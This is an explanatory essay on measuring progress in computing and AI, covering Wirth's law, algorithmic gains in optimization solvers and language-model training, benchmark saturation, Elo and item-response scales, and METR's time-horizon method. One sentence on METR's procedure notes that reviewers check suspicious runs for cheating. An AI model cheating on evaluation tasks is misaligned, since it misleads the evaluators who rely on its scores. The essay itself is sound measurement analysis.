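Cotton-Barratt offers several kinds of evidence for the law. In 1978 the philosopher Nicholas Rescher observed that the number of first-rate scientific discoveries had grown linearly while resources grew exponentially. The number of new drugs approved in the United States has also risen roughly linearly despite exponential growth in spending. Production costs tend to fall by a fixed percentage each time total output doubles, a pattern called the experience curve. This fits the law if companies learn in proportion to how much they produce and each breakthrough cuts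 costs by a certain percentage.

Moore's law could be an experience curve of this kind. If so, the number of breakthroughs would grow linearly, but the hardware would improve exponentially because each breakthrough would multiply the effect of the earlier ones.

None of this evidence is very strong. Rescher's result depends on judging which discoveries are first-rate, which is much like judging which programs are useful. Cotton-Barratt accepts that the trend in drug approvals may have causes besides researchers solving the easiest problems first. The theory also does not hold at the beginning and end of a field. A study by Roland Wagner-Döbler found a logarithmic relation between the number of first-rate contributors and the total number in mature fields, but a square-root relation in new ones. If software behaves similarly, the count may grow exponentially while computing is young and linearly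 later.

Other distributions give different returns, as *Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility* explains for charitable giving. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, usually treats its returns as logarithmic, but for GiveWell, which recommends charities, Open Philanthropy has used a model in which benefits grow as the 0.625th power of spending. Under that model, ten times the money does about 4.2 times as much good, and exponential growth in spending gives exponential growth in benefits.

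### Fading demand

A steadily rising count requires more useful programs at each new order of magnitude. In *Supply, demand, and technological progress*, Naik (2014) thinks that people's appetite for improvement declines once a technology is good enough. Demand would best support exponential progress if people instead always wanted improvement in proportion to what they have. For example, someone who wants three times as much storage today would, after getting it, want three times as much again.

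The evidence comes mainly from Naik's own purchases. In the 1990s, ordinary documents and a few simple games filled a 270-megabyte hard disk. By 2013 Naik had 500 gigabytes and no longer had to think about space for books or music, although a large film collection could still be a problem. Flash drives improved even faster. Naik paid $50 for 128 megabytes in 2005 and $32 for 64 gigabytes in 2012, so the price per gigabyte fell 800-fold in seven years. Yet friends said they would pay only $45 to $85 for a terabyte, when $85 bought an eighth of a terabyte.

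These examples suggest that useful programs cluster around the computing power needed for text, music and video, and that few household uses need more. The number of practical uses would then follow an S-curve, levelling off as computers get faster. Weak demand could also slow improvements in hardware, since manufacturers need a growing market.

Readers of the essay objected that people who don't need a bigger disk at home may still store photos and videos online, which requires disks in data centers. They also argued that consumers who spend less on storage will spend more on something else, that each advance in computing becomes easier to afford in a growing economy, and that new uses may appear once the hardware is cheap. Naik had anticipated the last point and agreed that new applications could revive demand. But if growth in storage also depends on progress in processors and software,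 a delay in either can interrupt it, making steady exponential growth less likely.

Naik's examples are reasonable evidence about household storage in 2014 but a poor guide to computing as a whole, because AI has since created enormous demand at far higher cost. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, according to the Epoch AI figures given earlier. Most buyers are companies, so households may still have about as much storage as they want.

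### Software that absorbs hardware gains

Faster hardware increases the count only if programs' computing needs don't grow just as fast. According to Wirth's law, software slows down more rapidly than hardware speeds up. The computer scientist Niklaus Wirth discussed this idea in a 1995 article and credited it to Martin Reiser. Wirth blamed rapid hardware progress, which makes wasteful software tolerable, and customers who can't tell essential features from ones that are nice to have. To show that programmers could do better, he developed a compact system called Oberon, which needed a fraction of the usual memory and processing power.

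In the even-spread example, suppose that the computation every program needs doubles every four years. This cancels half of the hardware's progress, so the count rises by 0.75 a year and reaches 25 rather than 40 in year 20. If the computation needed doubles every two years, the count stays at ten. Under Gates's law, a stronger version of Wirth's law, the speed of software halves every 18 months. At that rate, the count would fall from ten to zero in 20 years.

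Computers still run useful programs at practical speeds, so neither law can be true of software in general. The laws are more plausible for word processors and other everyday programs, where developers can use up extra speed without annoying users until the delay becomes too long to tolerate. Some of the extra operations also provide features that people want, so the new version is partly a different program. Where speed is valuable enough, programmers work hard to make programs faster, as the MLPerf results showed for AI training.

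### Problems with counting programs

Any count of useful programs depends on what the person counting considers useful and what they consider a separate program. A spreadsheet could be one program or thousands, because people use it for budgets, timetables and scientific data. Someone who counts each video editing effect separately will find a cluster of programs where someone who counts video editing as a single program finds an even spread.

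Counting programs also gives a minor game the same weight as a weather forecast. Suppose each of the ten programs that need the least computation in the even-spread example is worth one unit, and a program's value doubles with each further order of magnitude of computation. The 40 programs of year 20 are then worth 10 + 20 + 40 + 80 = 150 units, and the total eventually doubles every 6.6 years. If a program's value instead halves with each order of magnitude, the same 40 programs are worth less than 19 units, and the total can never reach 20. The number of programs grows linearly in both cases, but their total value grows exponentially in the first and levels off in the second.

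A harder problem is that people write many programs only once the hardware can run them. A survey of existing software in year 20 would find plenty of programs that need up to 10^13 operations and very few that need more, so the number of useful programs would seem to have almost reached its ceiling. A survey in year 30 would give the same impression, but with a higher ceiling. Existing software is therefore weak evidence of how many useful programs current machines can't run at practical speed.

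A fixed list of tasks avoids some of these problems. Researchers can choose the tasks in advance, including ones that no current machine can do, and check each year how many have become practical. The result still depends on who chose the tasks, and the list leaves out any that nobody has thought of.

### AI models on consumer machines

Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025), in *Intelligence per Watt*, did something close to this for AI models that can run on a person's own computer. They collected about a million questions, roughly half from real ChatGPT conversations and most of the rest from a large set of reasoning problems. Then they tested a leading local model and leading hardware from each of three years:

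| Year | Model | Hardware | Questions answered successfully |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Mixtral 8x7B | Nvidia Quadro RTX 6000 | 23.2% |
| 2024 | Llama 3.1 8B | Nvidia RTX 6000 Ada | 48.7% |
| 2025 | GPT-OSS 120B | Apple M4 Max | 71.3% |

Success meant a correct answer on reasoning problems and, in chat, an answer that an AI judge rated at least as good as a much larger model's.

The share rose by about 24 percentage points a year, close to a straight line. That can't continue for long because the list is fixed, and the line would reach 95% in 2026 and 119% in 2027. A logistic curve fits about as well. The odds of success (successes divided by failures) nearly tripled each year, and at that pace the share would be about 88% in 2026 and 95% in 2027. Three data points aren't enough to establish the shape of the trend, but progress was noticeably slower on the hardest reasoning problems, which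 suggests that the yearly gains will shrink.

These percentages probably overstate how much is practical, because they measure answer quality without a time limit and cover single questions, which are easier than long tasks. The machines also aren't comparable, since the 2023 model fits on a card with 24 gigabytes of memory, while the 2025 model ran on a computer with 128. Saad-Falcon and colleagues also report 88.7%, but this counts a question as answered if any of more than 20 local models succeeds. To match that result, a user would have to know in advance which model to ask.

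Progress has been faster still when money is the limit. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given score on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering fell by a factor of five to ten each year. If useful AI tasks were spread as evenly as the programs in the example, with ten per order of magnitude of cost, seven to ten more would become affordable each year. Better hardware, better algorithms and economic forces all contributed to the fall in prices.

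Another measure of progress is how long home computers take to match the most capable models anywhere, called frontier models. Using data up to August 2025, Epoch AI compared frontier models with open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download) that fit on a single gaming card. The average lag was about seven months on two tests of knowledge and reasoning, six on a composite index and 12 in LM Arena, where users vote on models' answers. For example, OpenAI's o1 scored 75% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, in December 2024. By July 2025, EXAONE 4.0 32B, which fits on a gaming card, scored 74%.

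The longer lag in LM Arena may be more realistic, because developers of small models are more likely to optimize them for particular tests. Even by that measure, the small models were catching up, gaining 125 rating points a year while frontier models gained 80. If the lag stays constant, the trend for home computers follows the same curve as the frontier, several months behind. For open-weight models of any size, including those far too large for a home computer, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) puts the lag since January 2026 at four months, slightly more than in October 2025.

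For these models, memory is often a stricter limit than speed. Epoch AI estimates that a card with 24 gigabytes can hold a compressed model of about 27 billion parameters, and that a next-generation card with 32 gigabytes can hold one of about 40 billion. A third more memory allows almost 50% more parameters because the record of the conversation and other overhead take up about nine gigabytes on either card. If a model is slightly too large for the card, some of its parameters have to be stored elsewhere, which usually makes it much slower. A new card with more memory can therefore make a whole group of models practical at once.

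Even a model that fits may be too slow for some uses. In August 2026 Meta released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model that can use other software to carry out tasks in several steps. *Agents Leave the Cloud* reports that it produces 233 tokens per second on an Nvidia RTX 5090, or about 2,300 tokens in ten seconds, which is enough for a short answer. But Epoch AI estimates that models that reason at length before answering can average 20,000 tokens, which would take 86 seconds at that speed. The speed also depends on a small helper model that guesses the next tokens. Without it, 20,000 tokens would take more than four minutes.

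Slower hardware makes the problem worse. In *We installed Alibaba's 9-billion-parameter qwen3.5-9b AI on a USB hard drive*, Buntz (2026) ran the model on a MacBook. The model beats GPT-OSS 120B on several tests despite being about one-twelfth the size, but it spent 41 seconds thinking about whether Taiwan or mainland China produces better oolong tea. Colibrì, an experimental program that runs a 1.5-terabyte model with only 25 gigabytes of memory, is an even more extreme case. *Colibrì proof-of-concept gains frontier-level 1.5-TB AI model* (Ferreira, 2026) describes it as slow but a start. At its current speed, it could count as practical only for work that can wait, such as an overnight job.

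## How better algorithms change each measure

An algorithm is a step-by-step method for solving a problem, and a better one needs fewer operations. It reduces the work W in the running-time formula T = W / S and leaves the speed S unchanged. Suppose better algorithms halve the work in the example calculation, which starts at 10^15 operations, every two years, while the machine's speed still doubles every two years. The running time then halves every year. It falls to 16 minutes in year 10, compared with 8.7 hours with faster machines alone, and reaches one second in year 20 instead of year 40.

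Better algorithms don't raise the number of operations a machine performs in a day, so counting the operations done in a fixed time misses this progress. It appears only in the size of the largest problem the machine can solve in that time. If a problem of size n takes n² operations, hardware that doubles in speed every two years doubles the largest n every four years. If better algorithms also halve the operations needed for each size every two years, the largest n doubles every two years.

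Better algorithms also make more programs practical. In the even-spread example, with ten useful programs in each order of magnitude, if the work each program requires halves every two years, the count rises by 3 a year instead of 1.5 and reaches 70 in year 20 instead of 40. A real count would rise less smoothly, because a faster chip helps almost every program, while a better way to compress video helps only programs that handle video.

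### Constant factors and growth with size

Suppose a method takes n² operations for a problem of size n. One programmer tunes it to take a tenth as many operations, and another invents a method that takes 1,000 × n operations.

| Problem size n | Old method | Tuned method | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| 10,000 | 100 million | 10 million | 10 million |
| 1,000,000 | 1 trillion | 100 billion | 1 billion |

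Suppose tuning gives an algorithm a constant-factor gain, making it ten times faster at every problem size, while a new algorithm changes how running time grows with size. The new algorithm is ten times slower than the old one at size 100, ten times faster at size 10,000 and a thousand times faster at size one million, so anyone who tests it only on small problems will reject it.

Tuning the old method gives a one-time increase of about 3.2 times in the largest problem that fits in a day, but that size still doubles every four years as hardware improves. With the new method it doubles every two years, as the earlier table of problem sizes implies. The new method's advantage therefore keeps growing as people buy faster machines, even if nobody improves either method again.

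### Six domains in 2013

Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, collected evidence on how fast algorithms improve. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with advanced AI, published the study as a guide to how fast AI might improve once its intelligence depends on software. One of the six domains, game playing, covers both chess and Go:

| Domain | Progress | Share from algorithms |
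|---|---|---|
| Boolean satisfiability (SAT) | 5–15% a year in competitions | All |
| Chess | 50 Elo points a year for four decades | About half |
| Go | One stone (a unit of handicap) a year for three decades | About half |
| Factoring | Record number grows by 5.5 digits a year | Unclear |
| Physics simulations | Varies | About half |
| Mixed-integer programming | Speed doubles every year | All |
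| Machine learning | Shrinking gains in percentage accuracy | Not estimated |

Solving a SAT problem means finding out whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true. Mixed-integer programming finds the best plan when some quantities, such as the number of trucks, must be whole numbers.

Grace concluded that algorithms had contributed 50% to 100% as much to progress as hardware, mostly in small steps that form a fairly smooth curve over several years. The figures for physics and mixed-integer programming are probably higher than is typical, because people pointed to these fields after they had improved. Competitions announced in advance are better evidence, and SAT competitions showed much slower progress than retrospective surveys of the same field.

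Grace also observed that when progress is slowing by one measure, it is always accelerating by some other. For example, machine translation seemed to be improving more slowly in percentage accuracy, but an extra percentage point may be worth far more to users at 90% accuracy than at 30%.

### Progress in optimization solvers

Solvers, which are programs for optimization problems, have one of the best-documented records of algorithmic progress, because companies have sold distinct versions for decades and researchers can run old and new ones on the same computer. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) describes such a test on 1,892 mixed-integer problems from universities and industry. On fixed hardware, the solvers doubled in speed every 13 months for 21 years, a gain of nearly 700,000-fold, compared with about 1,500-fold from Moore's law.

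*The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (2015) gives a similar software speedup of 780,000 times for 1991–2015, and 450 billion times for software and hardware together. For the total to be right, hardware must have become about 580,000 times as fast, but doubling every two years for 24 years gives only about 4,000. The software figure is therefore more credible than the total.

Progress was uneven. According to *The Mathematics of László Lovász* (2023), one new version was almost ten times as fast as the one before. At the average pace, a tenfold gain takes about three and a half years. The version's developers had added cutting planes, extra constraints that exclude fractional answers but no whole-number ones.

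Later measurements show slower progress. *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold and colleagues, 2022) found that better algorithms had made mixed-integer solvers about 50 times as fast in two decades, a doubling every three and a half years. For linear programs, which allow fractional quantities, the gain was about ninefold. Hardware became about 20 times as fast over the same period, so the total gains were about 1,000-fold for mixed-integer programs and 180-fold for linear programs.

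But Koch and colleagues warn that these averages considerably understate the progress in algorithms, because modern solvers take only seconds to finish many problems that the old ones couldn't practically solve. An average speedup can't properly include a problem that the old solver never finished. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) reports that 62% of the problems in a recent benchmark went from taking more than 24 hours to an average of 104 seconds. For a company with one of these problems, being able to solve it in a practical amount of time matters more than the average speedup.

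Solvers are still improving. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) estimates that the combined gain from hardware and algorithms since the early 2000s is a thousandfold to a millionfold, and attributes the algorithmic part to many small advances. On a standard set of 49 linear programs, *cuPDLPx* (2025), a solver that runs on GPUs, was three to four times as fast as its predecessor at moderate accuracy, and 6.8 times as fast when another program simplified the problems first.

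Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, came close to measuring a practical-program count. They gave old and new SAT solvers 200 problems each, with a limit of 900 seconds per problem, on computers from 1999 and 2019:

| Solver | Solved on 1999 computer | Solved on 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp (1996) | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff (2001) | 48 | 71 |
| siege (2003) | 37 | 93 |
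| Glucose (2016) | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL (2019) | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSat (2019) | 77 | 195 |

Old solvers on the old computer solved an average of 53 problems. New solvers on the old computer solved 94 and old solvers on the new computer solved 80, so new software alone helped slightly more than new hardware alone. Together they raised the average by 138 problems, about twice the sum of their separate gains. There is no single correct way to divide the credit, because the shares depend on which improvement comes first. Software adds 111 problems if the hardware comes first, and hardware adds 97 if the software does. The combined gain may be so large partly because modern solvers use techniques that suit modern chips. Many of the problems may also have been too hard for either improvement alone to bring within 900 seconds.

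### Why improvements multiply

Naik's *Stories for exponential growth* (2014) offers one explanation of how many separate improvements can combine into a roughly exponential trend. If a program runs an outer loop *a* times, and each pass runs an inner loop *b* times, it takes a × b steps, so cutting either number by 5% cuts the total by 5%. When the running time is a product of four factors, programmers can cut one factor by 5% this year and another by 5% next year, and the running time falls by 5% each year. If the running time is instead a sum of four equal parts, a 5% cut in one part reduces the total by only 1.25%.

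Naik's example is linear programming, where solvers contain algorithms within algorithms. The explanation requires each proportional improvement to be about as hard as the last, and Naik doubts that this is ever exactly true. If programmers can cut one factor this year and another next year, they might be able to cut both this year by spending more money. Naik therefore thinks the explanation can account for roughly exponential progress but not for a very precise trend. Naik suggests, without much confidence, that precise trends occur because industry roadmaps keep companies from moving much faster or slower than their suppliers and customers expect.

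Improvements can also overlap. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) measured how much several well-known changes reduce the computation needed to train a small language model. Multiplying the separate gains predicts a 21.7-fold reduction, but all the changes together gave only 7.9-fold.

A commenter on Naik's essay objected that algorithms can't improve forever, because every problem requires some minimum amount of computation on a given machine. (Theorists have constructed artificial problems with no fastest algorithm, but for inputs of one fixed size there is always a minimum.) Naik agreed that improvement must end, but replied that populations and economies can grow exponentially for a long time even though their growth must end too.

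A forecast of algorithmic progress depends heavily on how far today's algorithms are from the minimum number of operations a calculation needs. If a calculation takes 10^15 operations today and can't take fewer than 10^12, an algorithm whose work halves every two years reaches the minimum in about 20 years. Usually nobody knows the minimum, but some limits are easy to see. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, points out that engineers can't keep a chip busy more than 100% of the time, so gains from fitting AI training to the hardware can't continue exponentially.

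### Two ways to state AI progress

Better algorithms let AI developers reach the same capability with less computation, or a higher capability with the same computation. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined scores from 38 benchmarks into one capability scale and related it to training compute, the number of operations used to train a model:

C = k × ln(F) + b

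Capability, C, rises in a straight line when plotted against training compute, F, on a logarithmic axis. The slope, k, is the gain in capability from more compute. The quality of the algorithms, b, sets the line's height, so better algorithms raise the whole line.

Ho and colleagues estimate k at 0.168 and find that b rises by 0.297 a year. With compute held constant, capability therefore rises by about 0.3 units a year, a little over a quarter of the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5. With capability held constant, the compute required falls each year by a factor of

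e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

These are two descriptions of the same progress, but the first is a straight line and the second is an exponential decline.

Researchers call the second number a compute-equivalent gain. It is the factor by which the old algorithm's compute would have to increase to match the new one. Effective compute is this gain multiplied by the number of operations actually used. A training run of 10^25 operations with a sixfold gain has an effective compute of 6 × 10^25.

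Converting between the two descriptions requires a good estimate of k, but Ho and colleagues had data from only twelve models in three families. Their values of k ranged from 0.12 to 0.20, which gives central estimates between 4-fold and 20-fold a year. Including statistical error widens the range to between no improvement and 50-fold. The corresponding range for capability at fixed compute, 0.1 to 0.5 units a year, looks much narrower because it is on a logarithmic scale.

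### Why the estimates differ

Other researchers have tried to measure the same progress in different ways. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models using the methods and data sets of different years. Gundlach (2026), in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, analyzed a contest to train one small model as quickly as possible. In a review for Epoch AI in February 2026, Anson Ho gave a best guess that covers all stages of training. The results vary widely:

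| Source | What it measures | Improvement per year |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Small models, with better methods and data | 1.57-fold |
| Gundlach | One small model, with fixed data | 1.6-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Known improvements from 2012 to 2023, at the scale of 2023 | 2.1-fold |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Main stage of training, 2012–2023 | 3-fold (1.5 to 64) |
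| *The Price of Progress* | Running a finished model | 3-fold |
| Ho and colleagues | Training compute for a given capability | 6-fold (1 to 50) |
| Epoch AI | All training, Ho's best guess | 10-fold (2 to 50) |

Some of these figures agree only by coincidence. *The Price of Progress* measures the cost of running a model, while *Algorithmic progress in language models* measures the compute needed to train one. Byrnes suspects that running costs have fallen mainly because of distillation, in which developers train a small model on the output of a larger one.

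Even for training, estimates depend heavily on what is being measured. Byrnes notes that matching GPT-2, a language model from 2019, cost about $43,000 at the time and $73 in early 2026, a 600-fold fall. Byrnes roughly divides this into a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from better use of the hardware and 8 from better data. The algorithmic gain is anywhere from 5-fold to 100-fold, depending on which of these factors a researcher counts. Several estimates also leave out most of what developers do after the main stage of training, such as teaching models to reason at length before they answer. Epoch AI puts the gain from early reasoning models at roughly tenfold on some benchmarks.

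**Scale dependence.** Gundlach and colleagues found that the gain from the most important advance in language models grows with scale, as it does for the new method in the table of problem sizes. They compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, which it replaced. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. Extending these trends to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, gives a 352-fold gain.

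They did the same for the other improvements they knew of and got a total of 3,360-fold since 2012. In small models the total was less than 100-fold. On a logarithmic scale, the transformer and a 2022 correction to how developers divide compute between model size and data account for 88% of the larger total. These results may explain how *Algorithmic progress in language models* found a 22,000-fold gain even though most individual improvements are small. But the largest LSTM experiments used fewer than 10^17 operations, and the extrapolation goes to about 10^22, so the exact multiples are very uncertain.

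When an algorithm's gains depend on scale, the trend in its measured efficiency depends on which algorithm it is compared with. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large models that all use the same improved transformer, which is twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer at every scale. The models' efficiency grows by 63% a year relative to LSTMs but stays constant relative to ordinary transformers, and both calculations are correct.

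**Data quality.** Much of what people call algorithmic progress may come from better training data, as Millidge's *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* argues. Patel and Han tested this with budgets of up to 10^19 operations. From 2019 to 2025, better data brought a 12-fold gain and better model designs a 3.7-fold gain. Together they brought about a 15-fold gain, well below the 44-fold gain expected from multiplying the two. Gundlach's contest holds data constant, which is one reason its estimate is low, at 1.6-fold a year. A rough allowance for data raises it to about 2.2-fold.

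Patel and Han's experiments are good evidence about small models answering fairly easy questions, but they may overstate the value of data for large models, which can learn from lower-quality text without running out of capacity.

Some methods measure how quickly later developers reproduce an existing capability. One way is to compare successive models that scored about the same and measure how quickly their training compute fell. According to Epoch AI, Ho and colleagues used this approach and got a central estimate of tenfold a year, with results from 2-fold to 400-fold. The approach can go badly wrong. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold gain every month would compound to about 240 million-fold a year, so it is much more likely that the two companies differed in efficiency.

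Ho's guess of tenfold a year is therefore hard to accept as a long-run average, and Ho also finds its implications strange. DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2, so at that rate it would be nearly a million times as efficient, even though the two designs are fairly similar. The smaller experiments are more carefully controlled but leave out gains that appear only in larger models or later in training. A several-fold gain each year is plausible for the largest models, but the evidence does not support a precise figure.

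### Gains that don't carry over

Distillation can reduce the compute needed for an existing capability without raising the highest capability that developers can reach. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the capability of the model it learned from and took only 3% as much compute to train. The 3% excludes the compute used to train the original model. Developers whose largest training run used 10^25 operations can use distillation to make a copy of their best model that needs less compute, but it doesn't give them a better model for the same 10^25 operations.

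Conversely, an improvement may help the largest models while doing little for small ones. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which capability equals compute multiplied by the quality of the algorithms, but quality counts only up to the level of compute. With compute at 100, raising quality from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising quality further adds nothing until compute grows. In this case, a researcher who tracked only the largest training runs could see rapid algorithmic progress for years, but that progress would stop as soon as companies stopped building bigger models.

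Real improvements are probably less extreme, but the two measures are interchangeable only if an innovation saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. Suppose capability at F operations is 10 × (log₁₀ F − 20) with an old algorithm and 12 × (log₁₀ F − 20) with a new one. At 10^22 operations, the new algorithm raises capability from 20 to 24 and can match the old score with 2.2 times less compute. At 10^25 operations, it raises capability from 50 to 60 and can match the old score with 6.8 times less. A university that tests the algorithm on small models would therefore report a much smaller gain than a company that trains large ones.

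## AI capability measured on different scales

An AI model that writes a program or proves a theorem works through many steps, and one uncorrected mistake can ruin the result. Suppose a model makes a mistake in 10% of its steps in year 0, and developers halve this error rate every year:

ε = 0.1 × 2^(−t)

Here ε (epsilon) is the chance of a mistake in any one step. Error tends to fall as a power of training compute, so if compute grows exponentially, it is reasonable to assume that ε halves at regular intervals. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* estimates that each halving takes roughly 90 times as much training compute.

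### One error rate, four curves

If every step carries the same risk and the model never corrects itself, its chance of completing a task of n steps is

q = (1 − ε)^n

Solving for n gives the longest task that the model completes with probability q:

n = log q / log(1 − ε) ≈ −log q / ε

The approximation uses natural logarithms and works when ε is small. For a 50% chance of success, n is about 0.69 / ε.

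Engineers often state reliability in nines. A component that works 99.9% of the time has three nines, and a model with error rate ε has log₁₀(1/ε) nines.

| Year | Error per step | Score on a test of 10-step questions | Nines of reliability | Task length at 50% success | Success on 1,000-step tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 35% | 1.0 | 7 steps | 0% |
| 2 | 2.5% | 78% | 1.6 | 27 steps | 0% |
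| 4 | 0.63% | 94% | 2.2 | 111 steps | 0.2% |
| 6 | 0.16% | 98% | 2.8 | 443 steps | 21% |
| 8 | 0.039% | 99.6% | 3.4 | 1,774 steps | 68% |
| 10 | 0.0098% | 99.9% | 4.0 | 7,098 steps | 91% |

The test score gains 43 points in the first two years and about one point between years 6 and 8. The number of nines rises linearly, by one every 3.3 years. Task length doubles every year. Success on 1,000-step tasks follows an S-curve, so someone who watched only those tasks would see no progress for four years and then an apparent breakthrough. The success rate climbs fastest at year 6.6, by 25 points a year.

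The test score follows the same S-curve 6.6 years earlier, because its questions have a hundredth as many steps. The table shows only the upper half of that curve, where the score levels off.

The length of the tasks a model can handle also depends on how much reliability the user needs. If the user needs a 99% chance of success, tasks can be only about one sixty-ninth as long as those the model completes half the time, though this length still doubles every year. A model that catches and corrects nine out of ten of its own mistakes can handle tasks ten times as long.

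### A test with no room left

FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of very hard mathematics problems, shows how quickly models can approach the top of a percentage scale. When Epoch AI launched Tier 4, the hardest part, in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version and solved the one remaining problem that no AI had solved, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

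The best score rose by about 93 points in 14 months and can rise by at most 2.4 more. A model that made a tenth as many errors as Astra would score 99.8%, a gain of 2.2 points. In July 2025, a gain of that size would have raised the record from 5% to about 7%, and few people would have noticed.

Converting the scores to odds removes the 100% ceiling. The odds of solving a problem rose from about 19 to 1 against to 41 to 1 in favor, a factor of more than 700. But near 100% the odds depend on a handful of problems, and a perfect score makes them infinite, so comparing the next models will require harder problems.

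### Elo ratings and playing strength

In a game, the opponents can get harder too. Elo ratings, which chess players have used for decades, turn results into numbers so that the difference between two ratings predicts who will win. Leaving draws aside, player A beats player B with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

where R_A and R_B are their ratings. The Bradley–Terry model describes the same results with a strength, γ (gamma), for each player:

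γ_A / (γ_A + γ_B)

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* credits the philosopher Toby Ord with comparing a game to a lottery in which each player holds tickets in proportion to their strength and a single draw decides the winner. The strength and Elo formulas agree if γ = 10^(R/400), where γ is a player's strength and R is their Elo rating, so a lead of 400 Elo points means ten times the strength.

Suppose a program gains 100 Elo points a year and keeps playing an opponent that was its equal in year 0 and never improves:

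| Year | Elo lead | Relative strength | Games won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 400 | 10 | 91% |
| 8 | 800 | 100 | 99% |
| 12 | 1,200 | 1,000 | 99.9% |

Each column contains the same information, but the Elo lead rises in a straight line, strength grows exponentially and the share of games won levels off. Frontier language models gain about 80 points a year in LM Arena, which is the same as their strength growing exponentially at 58% a year.

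The right scale depends on what it is used for. People who want to beat a human at chess have not needed a better engine for years, since a program on a cheap phone can now defeat a world champion. For developers whose engines compete with each other, another 100 rating points matters as much as ever, unless both engines play so well that nearly every game is a draw.

### Epoch's capability index

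Epoch AI uses similar mathematics to compare models that took different tests. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the formula, from a branch of statistics called item response theory, for an index built from mathematics tests on the same kind of scale. The chance that a model answers a question correctly is

1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ (theta) is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. When a is 1, this is the Bradley–Terry formula with the question as the opponent. The model's strength is e^θ and the question's is e^b.

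A computer finds the model abilities and question difficulties that best explain all the results. Models that took both an old test and a new one link the two, so the scale can continue after the old test saturates. For example, a model with an ability of 4 gets 98% on questions of difficulty 0 and 50% on questions of difficulty 4. If its ability rises to 5, its score rises by only one point on the easy questions, but from 50% to 73% on the hard ones.

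The Epoch Capabilities Index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 by convention, just as the Celsius scale sets the freezing and boiling points of water at 0 and 100. The ratio of the two scores therefore doesn't mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable. Differences between scores are more meaningful, because each extra point multiplies the odds of a correct answer by the same factor on all questions with the same slope parameter a.

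Epoch AI used the index and three other measures to test whether progress had sped up. Three of the four began rising two to three times as fast when models that reason at length before answering arrived in 2024. The exception was a score based on WeirdML, a test that gives models five attempts to submit working machine-learning code and no outside tools. The three measures that accelerated rely heavily on programming and mathematics, so they are weak evidence about other kinds of work. Computers can check answers in those two fields automatically, which lets developers train models by trial and error.

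The test for acceleration also depends on the scale. One of the four measures was the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Epoch AI took the logarithm of this measure before testing for acceleration. If it had used hours instead, even a constant doubling time would have counted as acceleration.

Anthropic keeps its own version of the index. The Indian Express article *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The article covers a November 2026 investigation by METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR's summary was that Anthropic had made as much progress in one year as would have taken about two years at the historical rate.

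That claim holds only if a point on the index represents as much progress at the top as at the bottom. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability meets this condition. A degree Celsius is the same amount of heating at any temperature, but a small rise in a benchmark score may reflect a huge gain in what a model can do, or almost none. Lewis accepts that higher scores generally mean better models, but argues that scores can't establish how much better the models are or whether progress is speeding up.

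This objection is strong against any single number for "capability", because the index can be rescaled in ways that keep the models in the same order but turn a straight line into an accelerating curve. It is weaker against quantities measured in units that someone cares about, such as games won, dollars saved or hours of work done.

### How METR measures time horizons

METR's time horizon, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), is an attempt at such a unit. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure, which has three stages.

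First, METR pays skilled people to do the tasks, which are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. These people have about five years of relevant experience on average, and they usually get the same instructions and tools as the AI. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken by those who succeed. Second, each AI model attempts every task six times, inside software that lets it run commands and use tools. Reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating. Third, METR fits the results with a logistic curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which this curve crosses 50%.

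In METR's original results, the 50% horizon was about five times as long as the 80% horizon. A curve with that slope is

P = 1 / (1 + (L / H)^0.86)

where L is the length of the task and H is the 50% horizon. A model with a one-hour horizon would succeed on 80% of 12-minute tasks and 20% of five-hour tasks.

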